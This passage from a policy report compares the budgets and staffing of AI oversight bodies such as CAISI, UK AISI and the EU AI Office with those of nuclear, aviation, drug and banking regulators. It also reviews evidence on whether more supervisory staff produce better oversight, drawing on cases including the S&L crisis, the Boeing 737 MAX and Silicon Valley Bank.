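Even these figures cover different periods. The companies' capital spending roughly follows the calendar year, while the American fiscal year starts in October and the British one in April. An assessor could estimate CAISI's funding for calendar 2026 by combining nine months at $15 million a year with three months at $10 million a year. The total is $13.75 million, which raises the capital-spending ratio to about 52,700 to 1.

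Comparing budgets in different currencies also requires choosing how to convert them. Market exchange rates work well for computing, which costs much the same everywhere, but less well for salaries. UK AISI can hire a British engineer for less than an American company would pay, so converting its budget into dollars at market rates understates how many people it can employ.

None of these ratios measures whether CAISI can check a model. If Google built another data centre because more people were using its chatbot, the capital-spending ratio would get worse, but the next model would be no harder to test. The revenue ratio would improve if Anthropic's sales halved, even though CAISI would be no better at testing models.

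Research and development spending would be a better denominator because it leaves out most of the cost of serving customers. Computing used for research would be better still, since an assessor could compare hours of chip time without adjusting for different currencies or accounting rules. But developers' spending on testing their models and building safeguards matters most, because an oversight body has to check that work.

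Developers mostly do not disclose how much they spend on safety. They can fold it into research costs in their accounts, and even a company that wanted to publish a figure would have to decide which spending counts as safety. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons presumably counts, but training it to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Filters that screen every customer's request for signs of misuse could count as a safeguard or as a running cost.

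The comparison could change greatly depending on the missing figure, which is how much developers spend on testing and safeguards. Suppose a developer with $47 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on this work. That would be $47 million, about three times CAISI's $15 million. At 5%, it would be $2.35 billion, a ratio of 157 to 1. (Both percentages are invented.) An oversight body might reasonably hope to keep up with a company that spends three times as much on the same kind of work, but at 157 to 1 it would have to choose a few things to check.

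### Ratios closer to the work

A budget is more informative when divided by the amount of work it has to cover, for example by the number of frontier developers. CAISI's website listed testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft until the Commerce Department removed the page in May 2026, according to Transformer. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic makes five developers, so CAISI's $15 million comes to $3 million per developer. UK AISI would have about $17 million for each of the same five.

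This measure depends heavily on which companies count as supervised. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice. If the AI Office's $55 million were an annual budget, it would provide about $2 million per signatory but $11 million for each of five leading developers. CAISI also has to evaluate foreign models, whose makers have no agreement with it, so $3 million per developer overstates its budget for each one.

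Dividing the oversight budget by the number of major model releases is better, because each release creates new work. This requires a rule for what counts as major, such as any model that its developer describes as more capable in a dangerous field than the developer's previous model. Without such a rule, a company could double the count by giving two versions of a model different names.

Only part of CAISI's budget is available for testing. In IFP's plan for a full-sized CAISI, monitoring AI and running evaluations take $13.7 million of the $52 million for the four main areas of work, or about 26%. The rest goes on building new tests, writing standards, advising government and similar work. If CAISI divided its current budget the same way, it would have about $4 million for monitoring and evaluations. By the previous section's estimate, the current budget pays for about 33 people, nearly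 nine of whom would do this work.

| Major releases in a year | Whole budget per release | Testing money per release | Testers' time per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5 million | $395,000 | 45 person-weeks |
| 20 | $750,000 | $198,000 | 23 person-weeks |
| 40 | $375,000 | $99,000 | 11 person-weeks |

The release counts are illustrative. With a fixed budget, each doubling of releases halves the time for each model. At 40 releases, two people would have less than six weeks to test each model for cyberattack capabilities, biological weapons capabilities and anything else in the mandate.

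The cost of testing a model may also fall as a body gains experience. IFP expects that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so a centre could move engineers from building tests to running them. However, IFP also points out that evaluators have to experiment to find out what a model can do, because its performance depends on the software around it. They then have to read hundreds of pages of output to check whether the model solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A body can sensibly save some of this labour by skipping minor releases if it has a good way to tell which ones are minor.

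Growth rates avoid some of the problems with definitions. If about the same share of capital spending goes on serving customers every year, that share has little effect on the growth rate. The four companies' spending rose 77% from 2025 to 2026, while CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. The ratio of the companies' spending to CAISI's appropriation therefore rose from 41,000 to 72,500 in a year. Some regulators in other industries charge fees that can grow with the companies they oversee, but CAISI depends on Congress to increase its appropriation.

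With a budget this small, though, modest sums can change the growth rate a lot. If Congress granted the $27 million request, CAISI's funding would grow by 170% from the 2026 appropriation, but by only 80% if the loan counted towards 2026. An official could truthfully say that funding had nearly tripled, even though by the second measure it had only just kept pace with the industry's last year of growth.

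### Whether the ratios are worth using

The best argument for comparing oversight budgets with developer spending is that regulators and developers compete for the same scarce engineers and chips. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. In autumn 2025, technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven-figure packages, according to Transformer, many times what the EU AI Office was offering. Developers with more to spend can bid up the price of engineers and chips, so a fixed public budget buys less. If competition raised the yearly cost of a technical employee at CAISI from IFP's $350,000 to $500,000, the same $15 million would pay for 23 people instead of 33.

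So an oversight body should care about developer spending even if it does not want to match it, because that spending affects what the body pays for staff and computing. But an assessor can look at those prices directly. The salary offers that candidates turned down, the hourly price of a suitable chip and the number of staff who left for a developer would all be more useful here than a ratio of 48,000 to 1. Most of the $725 billion buys buildings and equipment, and much of its effect on the salaries of people who test models is indirect.

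One objection to these ratios is that checking a model costs far less than building one. A developer has to pay for the training run, the failed experiments before it and the data centres that serve the finished product, while an evaluator starts with the finished product. UK AISI has about $1 for every $8,500 of the four companies' capital spending, yet according to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found. This suggests that a ratio in the thousands doesn't make useful work impossible.

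The same reports list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, which has about a sixth of the money. But the two bodies differ in more than budget, so this does not show that a ratio of 8,500 is adequate and one of 48,000 is not. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and blames much of the centre's weakness on a lack of authority. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the administration's export controls took the model offline, but apparently had little influence on the decision. A larger budget would not have changed that, nor would it by itself have removed the limit in H.R. 9363 on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte's amendment would have lifted that limit too, but he withdrew it.

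The claim that checking is cheap holds best where a good test already exists. IFP notes that industry is already good at measuring general capability, so its plan assigns few government staff to that. Finding a hidden backdoor in a model, or showing that its safeguards will withstand a determined attacker, is still an open research problem, and IFP thinks CAISI could add many more people to this work before the returns diminished. These projects also need computing power, for which IFP allows 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $1 million a year for the whole centre on a $15 million budget.

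## Staffing and budget ratios in nuclear, aviation, drug and financial regulation

Ratios like CAISI's are hard to judge without knowing what is normal elsewhere. Regulators in older industries are the obvious comparison because they have overseen far larger companies for decades and most publish their staffing. Four of the five used here are American. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and oversees airlines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets. The fifth, the European Central Bank (ECB), supervises the euro area's largest banks.

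### Staff per reactor, manufacturer, application and bank

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives 1,887 FTEs for operating reactors in fiscal 2025, including a share of central staff such as IT and personnel. That is 19.9 FTEs for each of the 95 power reactors, or 15.8 without the central staff. The count excludes people who work on new reactors, fuel and waste, but includes those who oversee 29 smaller facilities, such as research reactors.

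The FAA's ratio is much less useful. The *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* reports that the FAA's aviation safety organisation had 7,477 staff on 10 January 2026 and oversaw 1,312 approved manufacturers. That is 5.7 people per manufacturer, but most of them work on airlines, pilots, mechanics and repair stations. Only 251 non-supervisory inspectors worked on manufacturing at the end of fiscal 2025, or one for every five manufacturers. This ratio excludes the engineers who evaluate aircraft designs, so it is too low for certification as a whole. Staffing per manufacturer also varies widely, because some manufacturers build airliners and others make a single approved part. The FAA assigned 57 of the 251 inspectors to the makers of large transport aircraft.

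In drug review, the ratio of staff to submissions varies by a factor of 25 depending on which submissions are counted. FDA staff record their hours by activity, and the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* converts the hours spent on new and brand-name medicines into 5,153 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* lists 157 new applications for that year, which gives 32.8 FTEs per application. The drug centre had 3,487 of the FTEs, or 22.2 per application, but the biologics centre, which had most of the rest, reviewed some of the same 157 applications. Companies also submitted 64 resubmissions, 280 supplements about how well a drug works, usually for a new use, and 3,454 supplements about changes in manufacturing. Counting all 3,955 submissions gives 1.3 FTEs per submission.

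Neither drug ratio is right, because a change of packaging takes far less work to review than a new medicine. Both also omit some work from the denominator, such as reviewing plans for clinical trials and watching for side effects after approval. The choice of ratio also affects the trend. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, FTEs per new application rose by 29%, from 25.5 to 32.8, partly because companies filed fewer applications, while FTEs per submission of any kind rose by only 3%. A better ratio requires the average hours that each type of submission takes, which the FDA can calculate because its staff record their time. Similar records at the EU AI Office would settle most of the argument about which staff count as technical.

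The SEC had about 5,000 staff in 2024 and oversaw more than 15,000 investment advisers, or about one employee for every three advisers. But only about a fifth of its staff examine firms, and many of the others bring enforcement cases or read the disclosures of listed companies. The ECB had more than 1,000 supervisory staff for the about 114 banks it supervises directly, or about nine per bank, not counting the national supervisors who work on the same banks.

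The table adds the AI bodies, using the counts from earlier in 2026 and assuming five leading developers.

| Body and staff counted | Staff | Units | Staff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, operating reactors | 1,887 FTE | 95 reactors | 19.9 |
| FAA, all aviation safety | 7,477 | 1,312 manufacturers | 5.7 |
| FAA, manufacturing inspectors | 251 | 1,312 manufacturers | 0.2 |
| FDA, drug review | 5,153 FTE | 157 new applications | 32.8 |
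| FDA, drug review | 5,153 FTE | 3,955 submissions of all kinds | 1.3 |
| SEC, all staff | About 5,000 | About 15,000 advisers | 0.3 |
| ECB, banking supervision | Over 1,000 | About 114 banks | About 9 |
| EU AI Office, compliance and safety units | 72 | 5 developers | 14.4 |
| UK AISI, technical staff | About 100 | 5 developers | About 20 |
| CAISI, estimated from spending | About 33 | 5 developers | About 7 |

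UK AISI has about 20 technical staff per developer and the NRC has about 20 FTEs per reactor, but the similarity is a coincidence. The NRC figure also includes lawyers, managers and IT staff. A developer with several models, such as OpenAI, is more comparable to the owner of a nuclear fleet than to a single reactor. A company with 20 reactors would account for nearly 400 NRC FTEs, while the EU AI Office would have 14 people for a company like OpenAI.

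### Budgets as a share of the industry

Budgets can be compared in the same way, though the industry figures are only approximate.

| Regulator | Annual cost | Cost per unit | Industry figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, operating reactors | $600 million | $6.3 million per reactor | $39 billion of electricity | 1.5% |
| FAA, aviation safety | About $1.8 billion | $1.4 million per manufacturer | About $250 billion of airline revenue | 0.7% |
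| FDA, drug review | $1.76 billion | $11.2 million per new application | About $100 billion of research | 1.8% |
| SEC | About $2.1 billion | $140,000 per adviser | None suitable | – |
| ECB, banking supervision | About €680 million | €6 million per bank | About €500 billion of bank income | 0.14% |

The nuclear share depends on the price of electricity. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $39 billion assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. At $30 the NRC's share would be 2.6%, and at $70 it would be 1.1%. The drug figure is the worldwide research spending reported by members of PhRMA, an industry association. Other companies also do research, so the true share is lower. The aviation figure leaves out manufacturers' sales because airlines pay for aircraft out of their revenue, so including both would count some money twice. The bank figure assumes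 that income is about 2% of assets. The SEC's budget can't be compared with a single industry because the agency oversees every listed American company's disclosures as well as brokers, advisers and exchanges.

CAISI's $15 million in fiscal 2026 was about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue run rate, far below any of the figures in the table, and the share would be lower still with other developers' revenue included. But the older regulators' shares also differ by a factor of up to 13. The ECB's share is lower than the FDA's because banks have very large incomes, not because the ECB is 13 times weaker. The differences in staffing depend more on how each regulator divides the work of checking between its own staff, the companies and other public bodies.

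### Inspectors who stay with one plant or one bank

Most of the NRC's 19.9 FTEs per reactor work away from the nuclear plants. The agency stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and had about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees who have safety concerns. If something goes wrong, they make the agency's first assessment.

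The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978 to learn more about conditions there and verify the operators' work independently. Living near a plant for years could make an inspector too friendly with its staff, so the agency limits each posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from socializing with plant employees. Inspectors must also tell their managers about any existing relationships with people at the plant.

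The rest of the 19.9 FTEs work mostly away from the plant. All oversight, including the resident inspectors, takes about 5.4 FTEs per reactor, central staff 4.1, licensing 4.0, supervisors and other support 3.5, and research 1.3. Training, emergency response and smaller tasks take the remaining 1.6. Routine direct inspection at a typical reactor took 2,018 hours a year until recently, excluding security inspections, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). That is roughly one person's working year, so NRC staff work nearly 20 hours in total for every hour of routine inspection. A staffing plan for an AI regulator that counted only the people who test models would leave out most of the staff an agency like this one needs.

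The number of inspection hours is also a policy choice. In March 2026 the commission voted for a reduced inspection programme that, with earlier changes, cuts the 2,018 hours to 1,245. The 2027 budget request would reduce the NRC's staffing to 17.1 FTEs per reactor, with the number of reactors unchanged at 95. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the American nuclear trade association NEI, claims that the United States is the only country to require at least two full-time resident inspectors at every operating plant. If so, other countries regulate similar reactors without that requirement.

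Bank supervisors also dedicate teams to single companies. The ECB gives each large bank a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from the national authorities in the countries where the bank operates. An ECB coordinator, normally from outside the bank's home country, leads the team, and coordinators rotate every few years for much the same reason that nuclear inspectors do. Larger and riskier banks get larger teams, so team sizes vary widely around the average of nine. Specialists who work across many banks support the teams, and separate groups carry out longer on-site inspections.

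A dedicated team learns how one bank works and which managers to ask, and it can notice when an answer differs from the one the bank gave a year earlier. That knowledge would be valuable at a frontier developer, whose documents describe systems that outsiders rarely see. Placing two resident inspectors at each of five developers would take ten people, about a quarter of the 38 in the AI Office's safety unit. The office could probably spare them only by testing fewer models itself.

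The SEC supervises far more firms than it has staff. In recent years it has examined 10% to 15% of investment advisers annually, so a typical adviser could wait seven to ten years for an examination. It chooses which firms to examine based on risk and relies on the fear of enforcement to influence the rest. An AI regulator does not need to spread its staff so thinly, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

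### Delegation to private staff

The FAA has long relied on people outside the government to do part of its work. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 designees, who are private individuals authorised to carry out specific tasks for the agency. That was more than the 7,477 staff of its aviation safety organisation. The designees include 2,320 in aerospace medicine and 1,889 in aircraft certification. The FAA also delegates to whole organisations. Its aircraft certification service oversees 63 of these, many of them manufacturers, whose employees inspect products and approve technical documents on the agency's behalf. The company pays these employees, and the FAA supervises the unit they work in.

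When a regulator delegates checks to a manufacturer's employees, its headcount understates how many people do the checking. Suppose that 1,000 people check whether a manufacturer's aircraft meet the rules, 50 of them at the regulator and 950 at the manufacturer (invented figures). If the government hired the other 950, its headcount and payroll would grow twentyfold. Anyone who measured oversight by the ratio of public staff to manufacturers would see an equally large increase, although the same people would be doing the same checks.

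The FAA's figures show a similar effect. Its 251 manufacturing inspectors amount to 0.2 per manufacturer, but adding the 1,889 aircraft certification designees raises the ratio to 1.6. The combined ratio is rough because it treats designees as full-time when many are not, and it leaves out both the FAA's engineers and company employees who work for the 63 organisations but are not individual designees. Still, a comparison of the FAA with a regulator that does all its own checking would have to include designees and these employees.

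Moving the 950 people onto the public payroll could still matter, because it would change who can promote or dismiss them. An employee who refuses to approve a part may be delaying a delivery that her own manager has promised. After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress told the FAA to strengthen its oversight of these employees, and the agency has since set out clearer procedures for identifying and handling interference in their work. Delegation therefore requires the regulator's remaining staff to supervise the people doing the checking and protect them from pressure.

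Other regulators also delegate. FINRA, a private body that American brokers fund, is their first-line supervisor and examines them routinely. It has about 4,000 employees, and the SEC, which oversees it, has only slightly more for all of its work. The NRC is moving toward delegating its security drills, which test a plant's guards with a mock attack. It currently leads the drills, but by 2028 the plants will lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The drills will then require fewer NRC staff.

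Frontier AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. Unlike the FAA, none of the three AI bodies appoints the employees who run these tests or has a procedure for protecting them from their managers. An assessor should report these employees separately, because including them in the oversight system would overstate its capacity and leaving them out would miss most of the people who do the testing. The assessor should also record who can overrule them.

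### Fees that pay for review

Fees from drug companies covered 77% of the $1.76 billion cost of the FDA's drug review in fiscal 2025. A fifth of the planned fee income comes from charges for new applications and the rest from annual charges on approved products. The FDA pools the money, so a company's fee does not pay for the review of its own drug. Staffing for drug review grew from 4,461 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2021 to 5,153 in 2025, while spending from fees rose by $250 million and spending from taxes barely changed.

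To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA collect and spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount from its ordinary appropriation on the same work. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million. The fee total also rises with inflation and, through a workload adjustment, with sustained growth in submissions. Hiring has lagged behind funding, however. By the end of fiscal 2025, the drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts linked to the workload adjustment.

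One objection to fees is that they give the industry influence over its regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that the FDA and the companies negotiate performance goals every five years, although other groups can comment. The next agreements must reach Congress by 15 January 2027. Many of the goals are deadlines, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications for new molecules within ten months of accepting them for review. By law, the fees can pay for much of the safety monitoring of approved drugs, but not for most other compliance work after approval or for reviewing advertising once a drug is on sale. A regulator funded this way can have plenty of staff for the reviews that companies want done quickly but too few for the oversight they would rather avoid.

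The law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from certain excluded activities. In fiscal 2025 each power reactor paid an annual fee of $5.3 million, plus charges for services such as licence reviews. The law also caps the annual fee, as far as practicable, at its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, so fee funding does not guarantee that a regulator will grow with its workload.

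If five AI developers each paid the annual fee for one nuclear reactor, they would contribute $26.5 million, almost exactly what the President requested for CAISI in 2027. The developers could easily afford this, but CAISI tests their models under voluntary agreements. If it also depended on their money, it would find it hard to publish an unwelcome result. The EU AI Office would be better protected from this pressure because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

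### One labour inspector for every 10,000 workers

Labour inspection is the best-known case of a staffing ratio becoming an international norm. In 1947 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 81, which requires governments to have enough inspectors to do the job effectively but does not specify how many. Governments must consider the number, size and nature of workplaces, the number of workers, the complexity of the law, inspectors' resources and the practical conditions of their visits.

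The suggested numbers came almost 60 years later, in a 2006 paper for the ILO's Governing Body. They were one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, 15,000 in industrialising economies, 20,000 in economies in transition from central planning, and 40,000 in the least developed countries. These were benchmarks to approach, with no legal force, but they have since become a common test. The US Department of Labor uses them in its yearly reports on child labour to judge whether other governments have enough inspectors, and European trade unions have used them to criticise cuts.

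The ratio is popular because anyone can calculate it from two published numbers, and a government that falls far short can be pressed to explain why. But it leaves out most of what governments are supposed to consider under the convention. The benchmark is one inspector for 10,000 workers, whether they all work in one factory, which the inspector could visit every month, or in 2,000 shops with five workers each, which would take the inspector years to visit. It also leaves out how dangerous the work is, whether inspectors can impose fines, and whether they have a car.

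The benchmarks are also least demanding for the poorest countries, where work is often more dangerous. They seem to reflect what governments can afford at least as much as what workers need. Comparisons with them also depend on who counts as an inspector. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, says that it and its state partners have about one inspector for every 70,000 workers, which is seven times as many workers per inspector as the ILO's benchmark for a rich country. But those inspectors deal only with health and safety, and other agencies enforce the laws on wages and hours. In many countries one inspector does both jobs.

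A similar norm for AI, such as 20 technical staff for every frontier developer, would be easy to invent but would have even less basis than the ILO's. It might help campaigners embarrass a government that employs two, but officials would soon learn to meet it by reclassifying policy staff as technical or by counting fewer companies as frontier developers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

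The small number of frontier developers makes ratios of staff to companies misleading. A body that tests frontier models needs people who understand cyberattacks, biology, safeguards and the behaviour of autonomous agents, however many companies there are. Suppose it needs six specialist teams of five people (invented figures). Those 30 staff would amount to 15 per developer if there were two developers, but three if there were ten. The body would be equally able to test a given model in either case, though it would have fewer models to test with two developers. Counting the 27 signatories of the EU's code of practice instead of five leading developers would cut the AI Office's ratio from 14.4 to 2.7.

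Drug review is a closer comparison for new AI models, since both regulators face a series of products that need separate examination. If five developers made 20 major releases a year between them, the AI Office's safety unit would have about two people per release, against the FDA's 33 FTEs per new drug application. Part of that difference arises because the FDA figure includes other work, but much of it would remain if that work were excluded. The FDA also has more time, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, whereas an AI developer can normally release a model without approval. If an evaluation took ten months, the FDA's standard target for a new molecule, the developer might well have replaced the model before it was finished.

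The FDA's staff can also work faster than AI evaluators because they review evidence from clinical trials that drug companies run to known standards, and they can send back an application that is too incomplete to review. Nuclear inspectors also follow established written procedures, and research takes only about 8% of the NRC's staff for operating reactors, excluding central staff. An AI body has to devote a much larger share of its people to working out how to test for a danger, so a ratio borrowed from nuclear regulation would probably give it too few researchers.

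AI regulators also lack the long record of failures and near misses that older regulators use to decide where they need staff. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the 38% cut in inspection hours with 25 years of data, which show that plants' performance has improved and that some inspections take a lot of time and find little. Critics can check that reasoning against the inspection record and argue that the cut goes too far. No one has a comparable record for judging whether the AI Office needs the 38 additional people the Commission has requested.

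## Whether more supervisory staff produces better oversight

Staff numbers and budgets are worth collecting only if they help to predict how well a regulator works. Comparing companies that a regulator watches closely with those it mostly leaves alone is not enough to show whether more staff improve oversight, because regulators send their staff where they expect trouble. The best evidence comes from bank supervision. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, report that Federal Reserve supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on banks with the two worst ratings as on banks with the best. A simple correlation could therefore suggest that supervision makes banks fail, so economists have looked for cases where staffing changed for reasons unrelated to the banks.

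### A district that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 S&Ls. Later in the decade, each supervisor normally handled at most three.

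The bank moved because Dallas had a better airport and because Arkansas had lost the influence in Congress that once blocked the move. The health of the S&Ls played no part, so Kandrac and Schlusche could treat the move as a natural experiment. They measured how S&Ls in the district changed after the move and subtracted the change at S&Ls elsewhere (difference-in-differences). Their sample was about 17,000 financial reports from the end of 1981 to mid-1985, all from federally chartered S&Ls, which followed the same rules everywhere.

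| Measure | Change relative to S&Ls in other districts |
|---|---|
| Riskier property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital from accounting items such as goodwill, as a share of assets | Up 1.0 to 1.3 points |

The ranges depend on which other influences the analysis controls for. They are also averages over the whole period, and the gap in riskier investments had grown to about 7 percentage points by the end of 1985. The average S&L then had capital of about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half the value of those extra investments would have wiped out that capital.

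Excluding the accounting items, the unsupervised S&Ls' capital fell by about one point relative to S&Ls in other districts, even though their reported capital ratios made them look as if they were becoming slightly safer.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. They get this rough figure by applying failure rates from other districts to the extra risk and multiplying by the average cost of a failure. They also find that failures in the district cost the deposit insurer 30 to 48 percentage points more of the S&L's assets, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

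The main threat to these conclusions is that something else happening in the same five states could explain the results. Manela (2018), in slides discussing the paper, points out that a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, and Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil. But S&Ls in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no significant increase. These checks make oil an unlikely explanation. However, the evidence still comes from only one move in one district, and the statistical analysis treats the district's counties as separate pieces of evidence although they all went through the same event.

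In 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped, which makes a coincidence less likely. The visitors had no previous knowledge of the institutions they inspected.

The study can't separate the effects of staff numbers and staff experience. In fiscal 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. This is another reason to record seniority as well as headcount.

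### Extra hours at similar banks

The S&L district lost nearly all its supervision for two years. Most staffing decisions involve smaller changes, and two studies of Federal Reserve working hours are more relevant to those.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries have not changed since 1913. The fourth-largest bank in one district might be the tenth-largest in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that supervisors spend extra time on roughly the five largest banks in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They matched each of these banks with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. In the matched sample, which covers 1991 to 2014 and contains 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks, those banks received about twice as many supervisory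 hours as their matches.

The top-ranked banks had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The difference in risk was greatest when the industry was in trouble, so a comparison made only in good years might have made the extra hours of supervision look wasteful. *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends judging supervision over a complete business cycle.

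The biggest doubt about this study is that a leading bank in a small district may have other advantages, such as loyal depositors or weak competitors, that would make it safer under any supervisor. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks by market share to reduce this problem, but concede they cannot rule it out. Their records of hours also begin only in 2006, so for the first 15 years they had to assume top-ranked banks were already getting more attention. The study also excludes the very largest banks, because no similar bank elsewhere had a lower rank. Anyone trying to measure the effect of supervision on OpenAI would have the same difficulty finding a comparable firm.

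Eisenbach and his co-authors used the same kind of records for about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. They modeled how supervisors divide a limited number of hours, then looked for differences in hours that did not depend on the bank's own condition. One source was district rank, as in the previous study. Another was the examination timetable, since small healthy banks are due for examination only every two years. The third was how much work other banks in the district created for the same supervisors.

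They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its probability of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks with the worst ratings, the reduction is 8 points. Supervisors assign the ratings themselves, so extra hours could affect the ratings as well as the banks' condition, but the effects on outright failure and on low profits were similarly large. The other main source of possible bias is the local economy, which may be weak when many banks in a district need attention at once. That would harm the remaining banks however much time supervisors spent on them. The estimates control for each bank's current rating, and all three sources of variation give consistent results.

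Their findings also show how a total headcount can mislead. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50%, but it also moved staff toward the largest banks. Supervisory hours at banks with assets below $10 billion fell by more than 20%, after allowing for size and risk. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that this shift increased risk at small banks by more than it reduced risk at large ones, and so made the average bank riskier. The Federal Reserve may still have been right, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage. The AI Office would face a similar trade-off if it followed Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

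The study also found economies of scale. Supervising a bank that is 10% larger takes only about 6% more work, which implies about 52% more for a bank twice the size. If AI oversight has similar economies of scale, its staff should not have to grow as fast as developers' revenue, and a falling ratio of oversight budget to revenue would partly reflect those economies.

Other research mostly agrees that supervision makes banks safer. *Bank Supervision*, a literature review by Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but finds less agreement about the cost.

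### Faster drug approvals and later safety problems

Bank supervisors mostly try to prevent failures, while the FDA also has to make decisions quickly. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors compared the FDA's staffing with the time it took to approve new medicines. They found that approvals were faster when the agency had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. The main weakness of this evidence is that staffing rose in the same period as the agency acquired new deadlines and came under political pressure to move faster, so the effects are hard to separate.

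The deadlines may have led to more safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because very few drugs are withdrawn.

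FDA staff disputed the data and said their own analysis found no significant link. Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the conclusion, and a 2012 follow-up again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. The pattern may also arise because difficult drugs take longest to review and would have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them. So the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that deadlines caused harm.

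An agency can hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster but make worse decisions in the cases it rushes. Someone who measured only its staff and speed would see an improvement. The same could happen at the AI Office, which has a four-month deadline for answering national authorities. An assessor should compare the decisions the Office makes in the last two weeks before the deadline with those it makes earlier.

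### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds.

The FAA, which certified the aircraft, knew MCAS existed. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that disconnected groups had received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made its implications hard to recognise. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers and those responsible for pilot training said they did not. In 2021 the inspector general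 added that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

A count of the FAA's technical staff would have included both the people who knew about the change and those who needed to know but didn't. Staffing may have contributed, since the international panel also told the FAA to review whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. Boeing's own employees also did much of the certification work. But more engineers would not have helped much if nobody had told them what had changed.

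An assessor can check for this weakness directly by picking a late change to a product and asking each team separately what it knows about the change. Suppose a developer gives a model access to the open internet after an oversight body has finished testing it. The people who ran the test, the people who read the developer's safety documents and the people who handle incidents should all be able to say when the change happened and whether it makes the test results out of date.

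### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but did not act on them in time. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. In a review of its own supervision published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix the ones they identified. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement but had not issued it.

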